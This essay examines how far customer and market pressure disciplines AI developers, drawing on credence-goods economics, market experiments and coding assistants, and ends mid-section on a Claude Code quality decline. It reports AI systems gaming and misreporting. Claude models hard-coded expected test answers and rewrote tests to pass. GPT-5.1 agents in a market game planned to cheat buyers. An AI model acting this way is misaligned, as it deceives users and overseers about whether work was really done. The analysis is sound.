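# How well market feedback disciplines AI in different uses

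## Why might customers make AI behave better?

Companies sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and other companies use them to build tools for writing software, answering customers, tutoring pupils and much else. The models also misbehave by inventing facts, ignoring instructions and agreeing with people who are wrong. Many people who worry about these failures look to regulation or technical research for a remedy. Others expect much of the remedy to come from competition, because a company with a badly behaved product should lose business to a company with a better one.

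Market discipline is the pressure on a seller to behave well that comes from customers leaving, complaining, paying less or warning others. In AI, this pressure often has to pass through two sellers. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company or person that uses the model for a task or offers it to customers. For example, the software company Figma chose Anthropic's model Claude to power a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). A dissatisfied user complains to Figma, the deployer, and the complaint affects Anthropic, the developer, only if Figma passes it on or changes supplier. Deployers do change supplier. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its office software until it found Claude better at spreadsheets and presentations.

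### The argument and its advocates

The optimistic argument is that an unreliable or disobedient AI system is a bad product. Customers notice when it fails to do what they asked or does something they didn't want, and they leave, complain or refuse to pay full price. Even a developer that isn't public-spirited wants the revenue back, so it finds and fixes the fault, and the next version behaves better.

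In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense." They give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and takes the order literally, ignoring traffic laws or trying to steal. They expect that such a robot would be shut down and redesigned immediately. It would never be trusted with important decisions, because organisations give a machine that trust only after it has done well at lesser tasks.

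*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the economics of product safety to explain why customers might make AI safer. The argument rests on several assumptions: the company knows how safe its product is, customers know too, either before release or from seeing the harm afterwards, and customers prefer safer products and act on that preference. Under these conditions, unsafe products sell less or for less, and the maker's reputation suffers. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years will therefore pay for safety out of self-interest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, doubted that these incentives would be strong enough for AI.

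Some advocates make this argument, or similar ones, much more strongly than others. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took about the strongest position available. In an exchange quoted under Mowshowitz (2023), *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he wrote that the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a good way to make the systems safe "and we won't deploy them." One commenter there argued, seemingly correctly, that LeCun was claiming that people would see a threat and stop, not that there would be no threat, and that the real dispute is over how much warning developers will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

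Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, according to Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He expected gradual progress, with researchers correcting problems as they came up. Because his argument relies on researchers rather than customers to notice problems, it could still hold if customers notice little. Shah now heads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, and in an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 he still expected to see problems coming. The two also discussed why success at controlling today's systems is weak evidence about systems more capable than people.

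Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide an adequate incentive against accidents "in many cases" and want safety regulation to fill the gaps, a more moderate position than their line about business sense suggests. They say market forces fail completely when a company is so large that its eventual bankruptcy comes too late to matter, such as one whose AI agent controls nearly every consumer device and destroys data on all of them.

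Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the executives with most to gain from this argument, but he limits it to business customers. He told Kahn that businesses value trust and reliability, so selling to them aligns the company's incentives with safety. Consumer companies, he said, tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. On his account, market pressure may therefore make consumer AI behave worse.

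The best evidence in Kahn's reporting that safety attracts business customers comes from Salesforce. Its head of technology partnerships said that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company closer to Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Here market pressure reached a developer through a deployer, as the theory requires. But Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their tasks better, especially coding, and he warned that their willingness to pay extra might fade as rival models caught up. Anthropic's count of more than 300,000 business customers therefore doesn't show how much of Claude's appeal is safety and how much is good code.

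Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a May 2026 talk that "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*, 2026). She also acknowledged a tension over how quickly to release models. Anthropic had delayed its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns, and she described the discomfort of telling customers who wanted it quickly to wait. In that case, customer pressure worked against caution. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes a similar concern her brother had at OpenAI, before they founded Anthropic. He worried that market incentives, combined with the ease of improving models by adding data and computing power, could undermine safety.

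### Faults that buyers do not see

The main objection to the optimistic argument is that customers can punish only the faults they notice. Complaints stop when a developer removes a fault or when the fault becomes harder to spot, and revenue is the same in both cases. Commercial pressure therefore favours systems that appear to do what users want, whether or not they do. For example, users may accept a wrong answer in confident prose that they would have checked if it were clumsily written.

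An AI model can improve in ways users easily notice while getting worse in ways they may miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. A user could notice the warmth in the first reply but would need knowledge to detect the errors, and anyone choosing by test scores would have missed them too. The experiment doesn't show which model customers would have bought.

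Expertise on the buyer's side does not always help. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a health-software company, that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Many hospital staff can recognise sepsis, but none of them could have seen this flaw by watching a demonstration.

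Askell and colleagues expected such difficulties to be normal. Buyers can evaluate complex machine-learning models little better than passengers can evaluate aviation software, so they cannot adjust what they pay to the risk they run. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has commercial as well as safety value. It therefore suggests that governments and other funders acting in the public interest should specifically support the work that reduces accidents or misuse. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* goes further and questions whether methods developed by companies with products to sell are well suited to averting catastrophe.

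Buyers don't always have to notice an AI's bad behavior themselves, because reviewers, researchers, courts and journalists often notice it for them. How often this happens depends on what people use the AI for.

### Five conditions

Five features of a use largely settle whether market discipline can work there, and all of them are familiar from ordinary shopping.

Feedback is fast and verifiable when the buyer can soon confirm whether the product did its job. A customer can test a newly cut key right away and return to the shop within the hour if it doesn't work. Pension advice may take thirty years to prove bad, and by then it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to luck.

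Attributability is how easily people can trace a harm to the product and company that caused it. A wedding guest who falls ill along with forty others knows to blame the caterer. But someone who falls ill after eating at three restaurants in one day can't tell which was responsible, so the one at fault keeps its customers.

When people use a product repeatedly, a seller who disappoints them risks losing future sales. A neighbourhood bakery that sells stale bread loses a customer who would have come in every week, whereas a café beside a tourist sight has less to lose because its customers probably wouldn't return anyway.

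Damage is bounded when the buyer and seller can survive a single failure and learn from it. A bad haircut grows out, and the customer tries another barber. But a badly fitted gas boiler may kill everyone in the home, so no customer is left to complain.

A competent evaluator is anyone who can tell a good output from a bad one, not necessarily the user. Most drivers cannot judge whether their brakes needed replacing, but a second mechanic can, so a garage has a reason to be honest if it knows that customers may ask one. Outside evaluators matter most for what economists call credence goods, which are products whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using them.

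Customers' ability to discipline AI companies depends on five conditions, all of which are matters of degree. People are more likely to notice a fault when feedback is quick and evaluators are competent, and more likely to blame the right company when the fault can be traced to it. If customers don't use the product repeatedly, the company loses little when an angry one leaves. The damage must also be limited, or the fix will come too late for some people. The conditions can partly make up for one another. For example, one evaluator who publishes findings may serve a million users who could not have judged for themselves.

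### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies developing self-driving cars and find that commercial success has been "strongly correlated with safety", a link they think is causal. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, deploys conservatively and leads in safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse outcomes. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Waymo was ahead commercially, Cruise was about to shut down, and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and its outcome was still open.

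Four companies are a small sample, and one of them was undecided. A third factor, having a patient and very rich owner, could also explain the pattern. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and so can afford both caution and good engineering.

The larger difficulty with treating Cruise and Uber as examples of customer pressure is that officials stopped their cars, and passengers choosing a rival had little visible part in it. Uber's failure began in March 2018, when one of its test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the state's governor suspended its testing there. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information.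 Neither victim was a customer of the company whose car hit her.

The market did play a role afterwards. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. General Motors, which owned Cruise, announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It gave commercial reasons, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. But Cruise faced more competition partly because the suspension had held it back while Waymo kept driving. Narayanan and Kapoor call the loss of the licence "a big part of the reason" that Cruise fell behind, which is hard to reconcile with their description of regulation's role as small but helpful. The fairer reading is that a regulator turned a harm to a bystander into a loss of business, and that pressure from investors and competitors then led General Motors to stop funding Cruise. The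 case is good evidence that markets and regulators can discipline companies together, but poor evidence that customers can do so alone.

Tesla remains an awkward case because it has a reputation for being aggressive, yet it entered the robotaxi market as Cruise was leaving. It opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor each car. Meanwhile, Waymo kept adding cities.

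The longer history in the same essay supports the view that regulation was responsible for much of the improvement in safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries where companies raced to the bottom on safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Customers and workers found safety hard to assess, companies pushed the costs of accidents onto others, and the race ended once regulation made companies bear those costs.

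Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. The algorithms that choose what appears in a feed are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition made matters worse, as TikTok's success pressed rivals to make their own feeds rely more on recommendations. Market forces arguably did not align revenue with social benefit, and regulators were slow. They explain the difference mainly by how easily harm can be traced to a product. A car crash happens at a known time and place and involves an identifiable make of vehicle, so the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a feed is extremely hard to trace to the product, and even the research remains contested. Transport also has more than a century of safety standards, although in the early decades of the car people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

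Repeat use alone does not discipline a seller. Many people open the same social media app several times a day. Where revenue comes from attention, the company earns more when users return more often, so a feature that harms users while bringing them back will look like a success in the company's figures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future applications of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

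### Harms that never reach the buyer

Bengio and colleagues state that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Delay prevents fast feedback, and customers struggle to attribute diffuse or hard-to-trace harms to a particular product. A harm spread over millions of people may also give no single customer enough reason to leave, even if the total is large.

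They add that many of the potential harms fall on people who are not customers, a problem the five conditions do not capture. Their example is a system that makes sexual images of real people without consent. Its user may be entirely satisfied, and the person pictured cannot pressure the company by cancelling a subscription. Askell and colleagues make the same point with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, since brake failure endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's owner.

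Competition can also penalise careful companies directly. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. The size of that risk depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this gain may be small, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have done better.

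Lawsuits might make companies pay for harms that customers do not punish, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the firm that built the application, the deployer and the user, each of whom can blame the others.

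## When does buyer feedback keep sellers honest?

Few disappointed customers sue. Most just stop buying, and whether that keeps sellers honest depends on what buyers can find out about the product and how soon.

### What buyers can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted products by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect a coat before paying, so a coat is a search good. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which are often hard to judge even after use.

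*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses car repair as an example of a service that buyers struggle to judge. The driver can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. A mechanic can exploit this by replacing parts that were fine (overtreatment) or by charging for a filter he never changed (overcharging). He can also do too little and leave the car faulty (undertreatment). The driver will probably notice if the car breaks down again, but may never discover that a part was unnecessary or that he was charged for work that wasn't done.

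Buyers who know the trade seem to fare better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may like surgery less, so this evidence is only suggestive.

An AI model can be an experience good in one use and a credence good in another. Someone who asks a chatbot to rename a folder of files can open the folder and check the names. The same person, asking whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, may never learn whether the answer was right. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of a fluent answer with invented citations and a program that fails only in unusual cases. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, which found that people can perceive an algorithm's advice as a credence good even after using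 it repeatedly.

### What a returning customer is worth

In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how a seller might keep its promises without a court to enforce them. A seller that cheats risks losing the profit from returning customers. If the price is far enough above cost, that profit is worth more than the saving from cheating, so the seller does better by being honest.

A simple version needs four quantities. The seller earns a margin m from a customer in each period. By skimping once it saves c, and with probability p it then loses the customer. The discount factor d is what one unit of next period's money is worth today, and it can also cover the chance that the customer would have drifted away anyway. The customer's future business is worth d × m next period, d² × m in the period after, and so on, which adds up to d × m / (1 − d). Skimping therefore does not pay if

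c ≤ p × d × m / (1 − d).

With m = 10 and d = 0.9, the future business is worth 90. If skimping saves 9, the seller stays honest only if p is at least 0.1. The same threshold applies to a seller who considers skimping in every period. An AI company could skimp without committing fraud, for example by leaving out a round of testing or serving a cheaper model that makes more mistakes.

The probability p is the product of the chances that the customer notices the fault, then blames the right product, and then leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that in one use customers notice 80% of faults, blame the right product for 90% of those, and leave in half of the cases where they do. Then p = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and skimping costs the seller 32.4 in expected future business to save 9. In another use, p might be 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, which makes the expected loss only 1.08. Moderate weaknesses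 at each step compound quickly. A seller that skimped every time would earn about 45 from the customer in the first use and 171 in the second, against 100 for staying honest.

Fixing one weakness may not be enough. If every customer who noticed and correctly attributed a fault in the second use then left, p would rise only to 0.06. Publicity can have a larger effect. If each departing customer led nine others to leave, the expected loss would be ten times as large, or 10.8, making honesty barely more profitable than dishonesty.

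Delay weakens the penalty because money lost later matters less today. If the customer leaves ten periods later than in the basic case, the future business at stake falls from 90 to about 31, and p must be at least 0.29 to deter skimping. With a delay of 22 periods, the business at stake falls below 9, so skimping pays even if the customer is certain to find out and leave. The seller can also keep skimping in the meantime. Delay also tends to lower p, since people forget, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone traces a fault to it.

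An impatient seller behaves much like one whose customers are slow to catch it. If d is 0.5, perhaps because the company may not survive until its next round of funding, the future business is worth only 10, and p must be at least 0.9.

Four of the five conditions fit into the formula. Repeat use creates the future business, and fast feedback, attributability and competent evaluators raise p. The fifth, bounded damage, does not fit because the formula leaves out the customer's own loss. A seller stands to lose at most 90 from a customer, whether its fault costs that customer 20 or 2 million. Publicity about a disaster may drive away other customers too, but a court can make the seller pay for the harm itself, at least up to what the seller owns. Rare disasters are even harder to deter through lost business, because customers usually have nothing to notice if skimping causes visible harm only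 once in a thousand times.

Competition can both strengthen and weaken a seller's incentive to be honest. Rivals give a dissatisfied customer somewhere to go, which raises p, but they also push prices down, which lowers m. For honesty to pay, the seller needs a margin of at least 2.8 in the first example and 83 in the second. A price war can take away the profit that made the customer worth keeping. Where a developer and a deployer share the margin, each loses less when a customer leaves.

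### What happened when students played the market

Dulleck and colleagues tested these ideas on 936 undergraduates, in groups of four sellers and four buyers who played 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller learned which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. Buyers paid the price whether or not the treatment solved the problem, but received 10 only if it did. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

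The experimenters switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market. Liability required the seller to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem. Verifiability let the buyer see which treatment the seller had provided, so the seller could not provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they never learned how other buyers had fared. Competition let buyers compare four sellers' prices and choose between them.

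Dulleck and colleagues predicted from standard theory that either liability or verifiability would be enough for a fully efficient market, but only liability came close. The table shows efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| | Neither safeguard | Verifiability | Liability | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
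| Reputation only | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition only | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Without either safeguard, sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. Letting buyers recognise sellers increased trade and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment was still 56%. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that reputation may have made some buyers too trusting. Competition also increased trade and lowered the average price from about 7.1 to 5.4, but undertreatment was 73%.

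In the anonymous markets without liability, buyers traded 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment and 32% after being undertreated. Because they could not tell sellers apart, they traded less with all of them, so honest sellers lost business too. When buyers could both recognise and choose sellers, they mostly chose on price. With neither safeguard, they picked the seller with the lowest price for the expensive treatment 64% of the time.

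Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation had a much larger effect in markets for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this was because buyers in those experiments always detected cheating. That explanation fits overcharging better than undertreatment, because undertreated buyers could see from their payoff that the treatment had failed, and reputation still hardly helped.

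The experiment may understate what reputation can do. Buyers had no reviews to read, and everyone knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, which gave sellers a reason to cheat near the end. Verifiability, reputation and competition together also did much better than any of them alone, though they reached only about half the efficiency of the markets with liability.

The experiment probably overstates how well liability works. Its rules made undertreatment impossible, at no cost and without requiring evidence. A real court has to establish that the treatment failed and that the customer did not cause the failure, which Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge is often very hard in medicine. Buyers also paid more under liability, but in the markets without reputation or competition they still earned about twice as much with liability as without it.

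Even without safeguards, 27% of sellers in the basic market gave every buyer the appropriate treatment through all 16 rounds. AI sellers may not show the same restraint.

### The same market with AI agents

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) replaced all the students with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Four AI sellers competed for four AI buyers with the same treatment costs and payoffs, except that a seller without customers earned nothing. Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two parties' combined payoff. They ran 50 single-round markets for each condition, and 15 markets of 16 rounds.

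In the single-round markets without safeguards, sellers with no objective or a selfish one always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers stayed away, and the market collapsed. With liability, every buyer returned, as many of the students had.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and buyers returned, but sellers kept cheating. AI sellers with no set objective planned to undertreat nearly all buyers who needed the expensive treatment when buyers could not recognise sellers, and 87% of them when buyers could. For the students, the rates were 73% and 64%. Among AI sellers told to be fair or to maximise the combined payoff, the rate was about 6% or lower. The seller's instructions therefore affected cheating far more than the threat of losing a customer did.

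AI buyers did little to discipline sellers. They entered the market once prices were low enough and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave sellers. In a typical round, about three of the four buyers chose the same seller. A seller that attracts customers with a low price and then cheats them can do well in such a market.

Reputation had an inconsistent effect on buyers' incomes. Over 16 rounds, it raised their combined income from 103 to 184 when sellers had no objective, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when sellers were selfish. The sellers' plans are safer evidence than these incomes, because the income in one market didn't match what its sellers planned. Erlei and Meub calculate that a market in which every seller undertreats should produce 12 per round, or 192 over the whole game, but the market in which anonymous sellers planned to undertreat almost everyone produced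 234. Either the completed sales were more honest than the plans, or fewer buyers than intended had expensive problems.

Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability consistently helps people but not AI agents. But their human comparison covers only markets with competition, where verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% when there was no reputation. In the students' markets without competition or reputation, verifiability did not help. It did harm when AI sellers had no objective, and efficiency fell to 9% when buyers could not recognise the sellers.

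These results don't show how GPT-5.1 treats real customers. Erlei and Meub called the participants "Player A" and "Player B" and told each agent to stay in character and find a strategy for the game. A model may cheat in an abstract game and still give a patient honest advice. They also tested only one model. More usefully, they found that repeated dealing alone did not make sellers honest, even though buyers had a record of what each earlier purchase had earned them.

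Buyers may respond better to an AI seller when they can see its objective. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments with human participants. Sellers who cared about their buyers could out-compete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model with an objective that buyers could read. When buyers could not see the objective, they trusted AI sellers less than human ones.

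### Three theories of AI markets

Economists have begun to model AI markets, and they reach very different conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what buyers can observe.

Zhang and colleagues assume that only some users can recognise a reliable model. Two firms each choose whether to sell a low-quality or a high-quality model. The better one makes fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more to develop and run. Its maker can pay for certification, such as an independent audit. Certification is always accurate, but only some users understand it, while all users notice the delay. The average advantage users perceive is therefore the value of the extra reliability, multiplied by the share of users who understand the certification, minus the value lost to the delay.

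Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than Zhang and colleagues' own, that the better model's extra reliability is worth 20 to each user, the delay reduces that value by 2, and the model costs 3 more to run. If one user in ten understands the difference, the average perceived advantage is 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0. Suppose also that each firm earns 5 while both sell the worse model. Leaving certification aside, a firm that upgraded would earn 4.05 before development costs under Zhang and colleagues' formulas. That is less than the 5 it earns now, so neither firm upgrades, even though the upgrade would be worth about 6.7 to users and firms together before development costs. If every user understood the difference, the upgraded firm would earn 11.25 before development costs and would be willing to spend up to 6.25 on development.

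Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Both firms sell the worse model, although total welfare would rise if one of them improved. Better certification helps by increasing the share of users who reward quality. Liability works even if that share stays the same, because it makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell. In the example, a firm that avoided 10 per user in expected damages by upgrading would earn about 7.6 and could justify spending up to 2.6 on development. A legal minimum standard would force both firms to upgrade. Zhang and colleagues favour such a standard where mistakes are serious for nearly everyone, but consider it too blunt for casual drafting.

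The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review. Its pessimistic conclusion depends partly on the assumption that users who don't understand certification ignore reliability when they choose, don't learn from their own bad experiences, and don't follow the advice of people who do understand it. Zhang and colleagues reply that reputations form slowly when users cannot diagnose errors. That seems right for legal or medical advice, but much less so for a program that crashes.

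In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become harder relative to everything else. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience, and to how long the consequences take to appear. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap. They use the two costs to divide work into four zones.

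| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people could check in seconds. If so, most of the early evidence on market discipline comes from the cases that are easiest to check. They predict that companies will keep deploying agents as the work becomes longer and harder to check, because the company keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. In the reputation formula, the chance that anyone notices a fault then falls, and the saving from skipping the check grows.

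They also expect there to be fewer competent evaluators, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, and companies are automating the junior jobs that provide this practice. Using one AI system to check another may give false confidence if both miss the same errors.

The prediction depends heavily on verification continuing to require human time. Automated tests already check some software without a person reading every line, and similar tools could narrow the gap elsewhere. Catalini and colleagues think the bad outcome is avoidable. They expect some companies to compete by certifying and insuring results, which would give those companies a direct financial reason to find faults.

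Cheaper checking may not always help buyers, though. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models a buyer who can pay to check an expert's recommendation. The buyer gains nothing if checking is free, because the expert captures all the benefit of the trade, or if it is prohibitively expensive, because the buyer then wastefully rejects recommendations. The buyer and the expert both gain only when the cost is in between.

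*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for optimism. It examines whether a user could do well by choosing among several AI providers when none of them shares her goals. In its example, a doctor consults AI systems made by rival drug companies. Each system favours its own company's drugs but otherwise aims to help patients get better. Averaged across all the companies, the biases cancel out, leaving only the patients' interest.

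A more general assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goals, even if no single provider's goals do. The user values each outcome at u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the providers value it at U₁, U₂ and so on. The assumption is that there are non-negative weights, which nobody has to know, that add up to 1 and bring w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … within ε of u for every outcome, up to an added constant.

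In one version of the model, the user evaluates every provider and then deals only with the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider would gain by being the only one to change its AI model, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI model.

To see why, suppose she were doing worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering the perfectly aligned model. Since none wants to, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one she would get from an aligned model. Her goals are close to a weighted average of theirs, so she cannot be much worse off in the present outcome either, which contradicts the assumption. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who consults all the providers at once, provided that an aligned model could teach her the best action. They prove another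 for a user who sometimes chooses imperfectly, under further conditions on what she and the models know.

The researchers also tested whether a weighted average of AI raters can closely match a person's judgements. They produced 100 raters by rewording a single prompt, then compared the best weighted combination with the best individual rater. The combination's error was about 52% lower on ethical judgements and at least 70% lower on film ratings. The film test used real people's ratings as its target, but the ethics test used a language model's judgements in place of a person's. On films, a simple average did worse than the best individual rater, so having many models does not automatically help.

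The theorem applies to a user who knows how each model behaves and can work out how well it would serve her. A hospital that tests several systems for months might come reasonably close to this. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice they cannot check don't come close, and Zhang and colleagues' assumptions describe them better. The providers in Collina and colleagues' model also care about what the user does whether or not she chooses their product, whereas market discipline works through lost sales.

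The assumption about goals can also fail. Rival drug companies want doctors to prescribe different drugs, so they are biased in different directions. But if every provider earns more when people spend longer talking to its chatbot, they are all biased in the same direction, and no weighted average will remove the bias.

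## Do programmers catch what coding assistants get wrong?

Programmers are about as well placed to judge an AI model as any group of customers. They can run its code within seconds, many can read it, and they use AI often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of programmers reported using AI daily.

Switching tools is easy too. The software company that He and colleagues studied was using a coding tool called Cursor by February 2025, added Anthropic's Claude Code that summer, and dropped Cursor a year after its usage records begin. He and colleagues don't say why, but a supplier can evidently lose several hundred engineers as users quickly.

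If customers can discipline AI companies anywhere, it should be in coding. They do so fairly well when code fails visibly, but the evidence suggests they hardly do so at all when working code contains a security hole.

### What each check can find

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a feature that lets people import documents into a website from a compressed archive. A compiler first translates the code into a form the computer can run, and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language, so the programmer learns of a missing bracket in seconds. Assistants now make few such mistakes. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) puts the share of generated code with correct syntax above 95%, up from about 50% in 2023.

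Tests run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They would show that an archive importer loses files or crashes on an empty archive, but they would not reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an importer can handle ordinary archives correctly and still let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder.

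Before the change joins the main code, the programmer usually submits it as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on and approve or reject. A careful reviewer might notice that the code doesn't check where files end up. She might also see that it duplicates something the company already has, or that the assistant misunderstood the request, which tests often miss.

After release, users upload damaged files, very large files and files with Korean names. If these crash the program, users complain within days. But they don't complain about a security hole until somebody exploits it, and perhaps not even then if the attacker hides the attack.

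Over the following months, other programmers have to change the code and discover whether they can understand it. Research on this stage is divided. Studies cited by He and colleagues found growing complexity and more rewriting of agents' code, but a controlled experiment they also cite found no penalty when programmers took over code written with AI help. By then, several people may have edited the code, so it is hard to know whom to blame for any problems.

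### Models that gamed the tests

Passing a test is useful feedback only if the assistant solved the problem the test was meant to check. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report on a model released in February 2025, discussed reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, an online discussion, quotes the passage on coding, in which Anthropic reported that the model occasionally returned the exact values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to match its code. This typically happened after several attempts at a general solution had failed.

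A function that should work for any number might just contain the right answers for 1, 2 and 3, because the tests tried only those. One Claude Code user reported this and said that repeated attempts at the same function went no better. A programmer can easily spot the problem by reading the code, but not from the test results alone, since the function passes.

Anthropic's own evaluations found this fault, but user testing missed it because the behaviour was rare in normal use. According to the optimistic argument, customers will find faults like this and the developer will then fix them.

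In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier model tended to write such solutions (quoted in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). It also tested the new models for reward hacking, but it first published wrong numbers for one of the tests, "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", and replaced them only in August, according to the card's list of corrections (Anthropic, 2025). Customers who wanted to know whether the new models cheated less had to rely on Anthropic's own measurements, some of which were wrong for more than two months.

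Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) still reported evaluations of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes forms of it that no earlier model had shown. Anthropic has a commercial reason to deal with the problem, since programmers lose time and trust when they catch an assistant faking a result. But that incentive depends on programmers noticing, and a more capable model may find tricks that are harder to spot than a list of hard-coded answers.

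### When Claude Code got worse

Users were much better at noticing a general decline in quality. In early August 2025, some began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, but by late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated.

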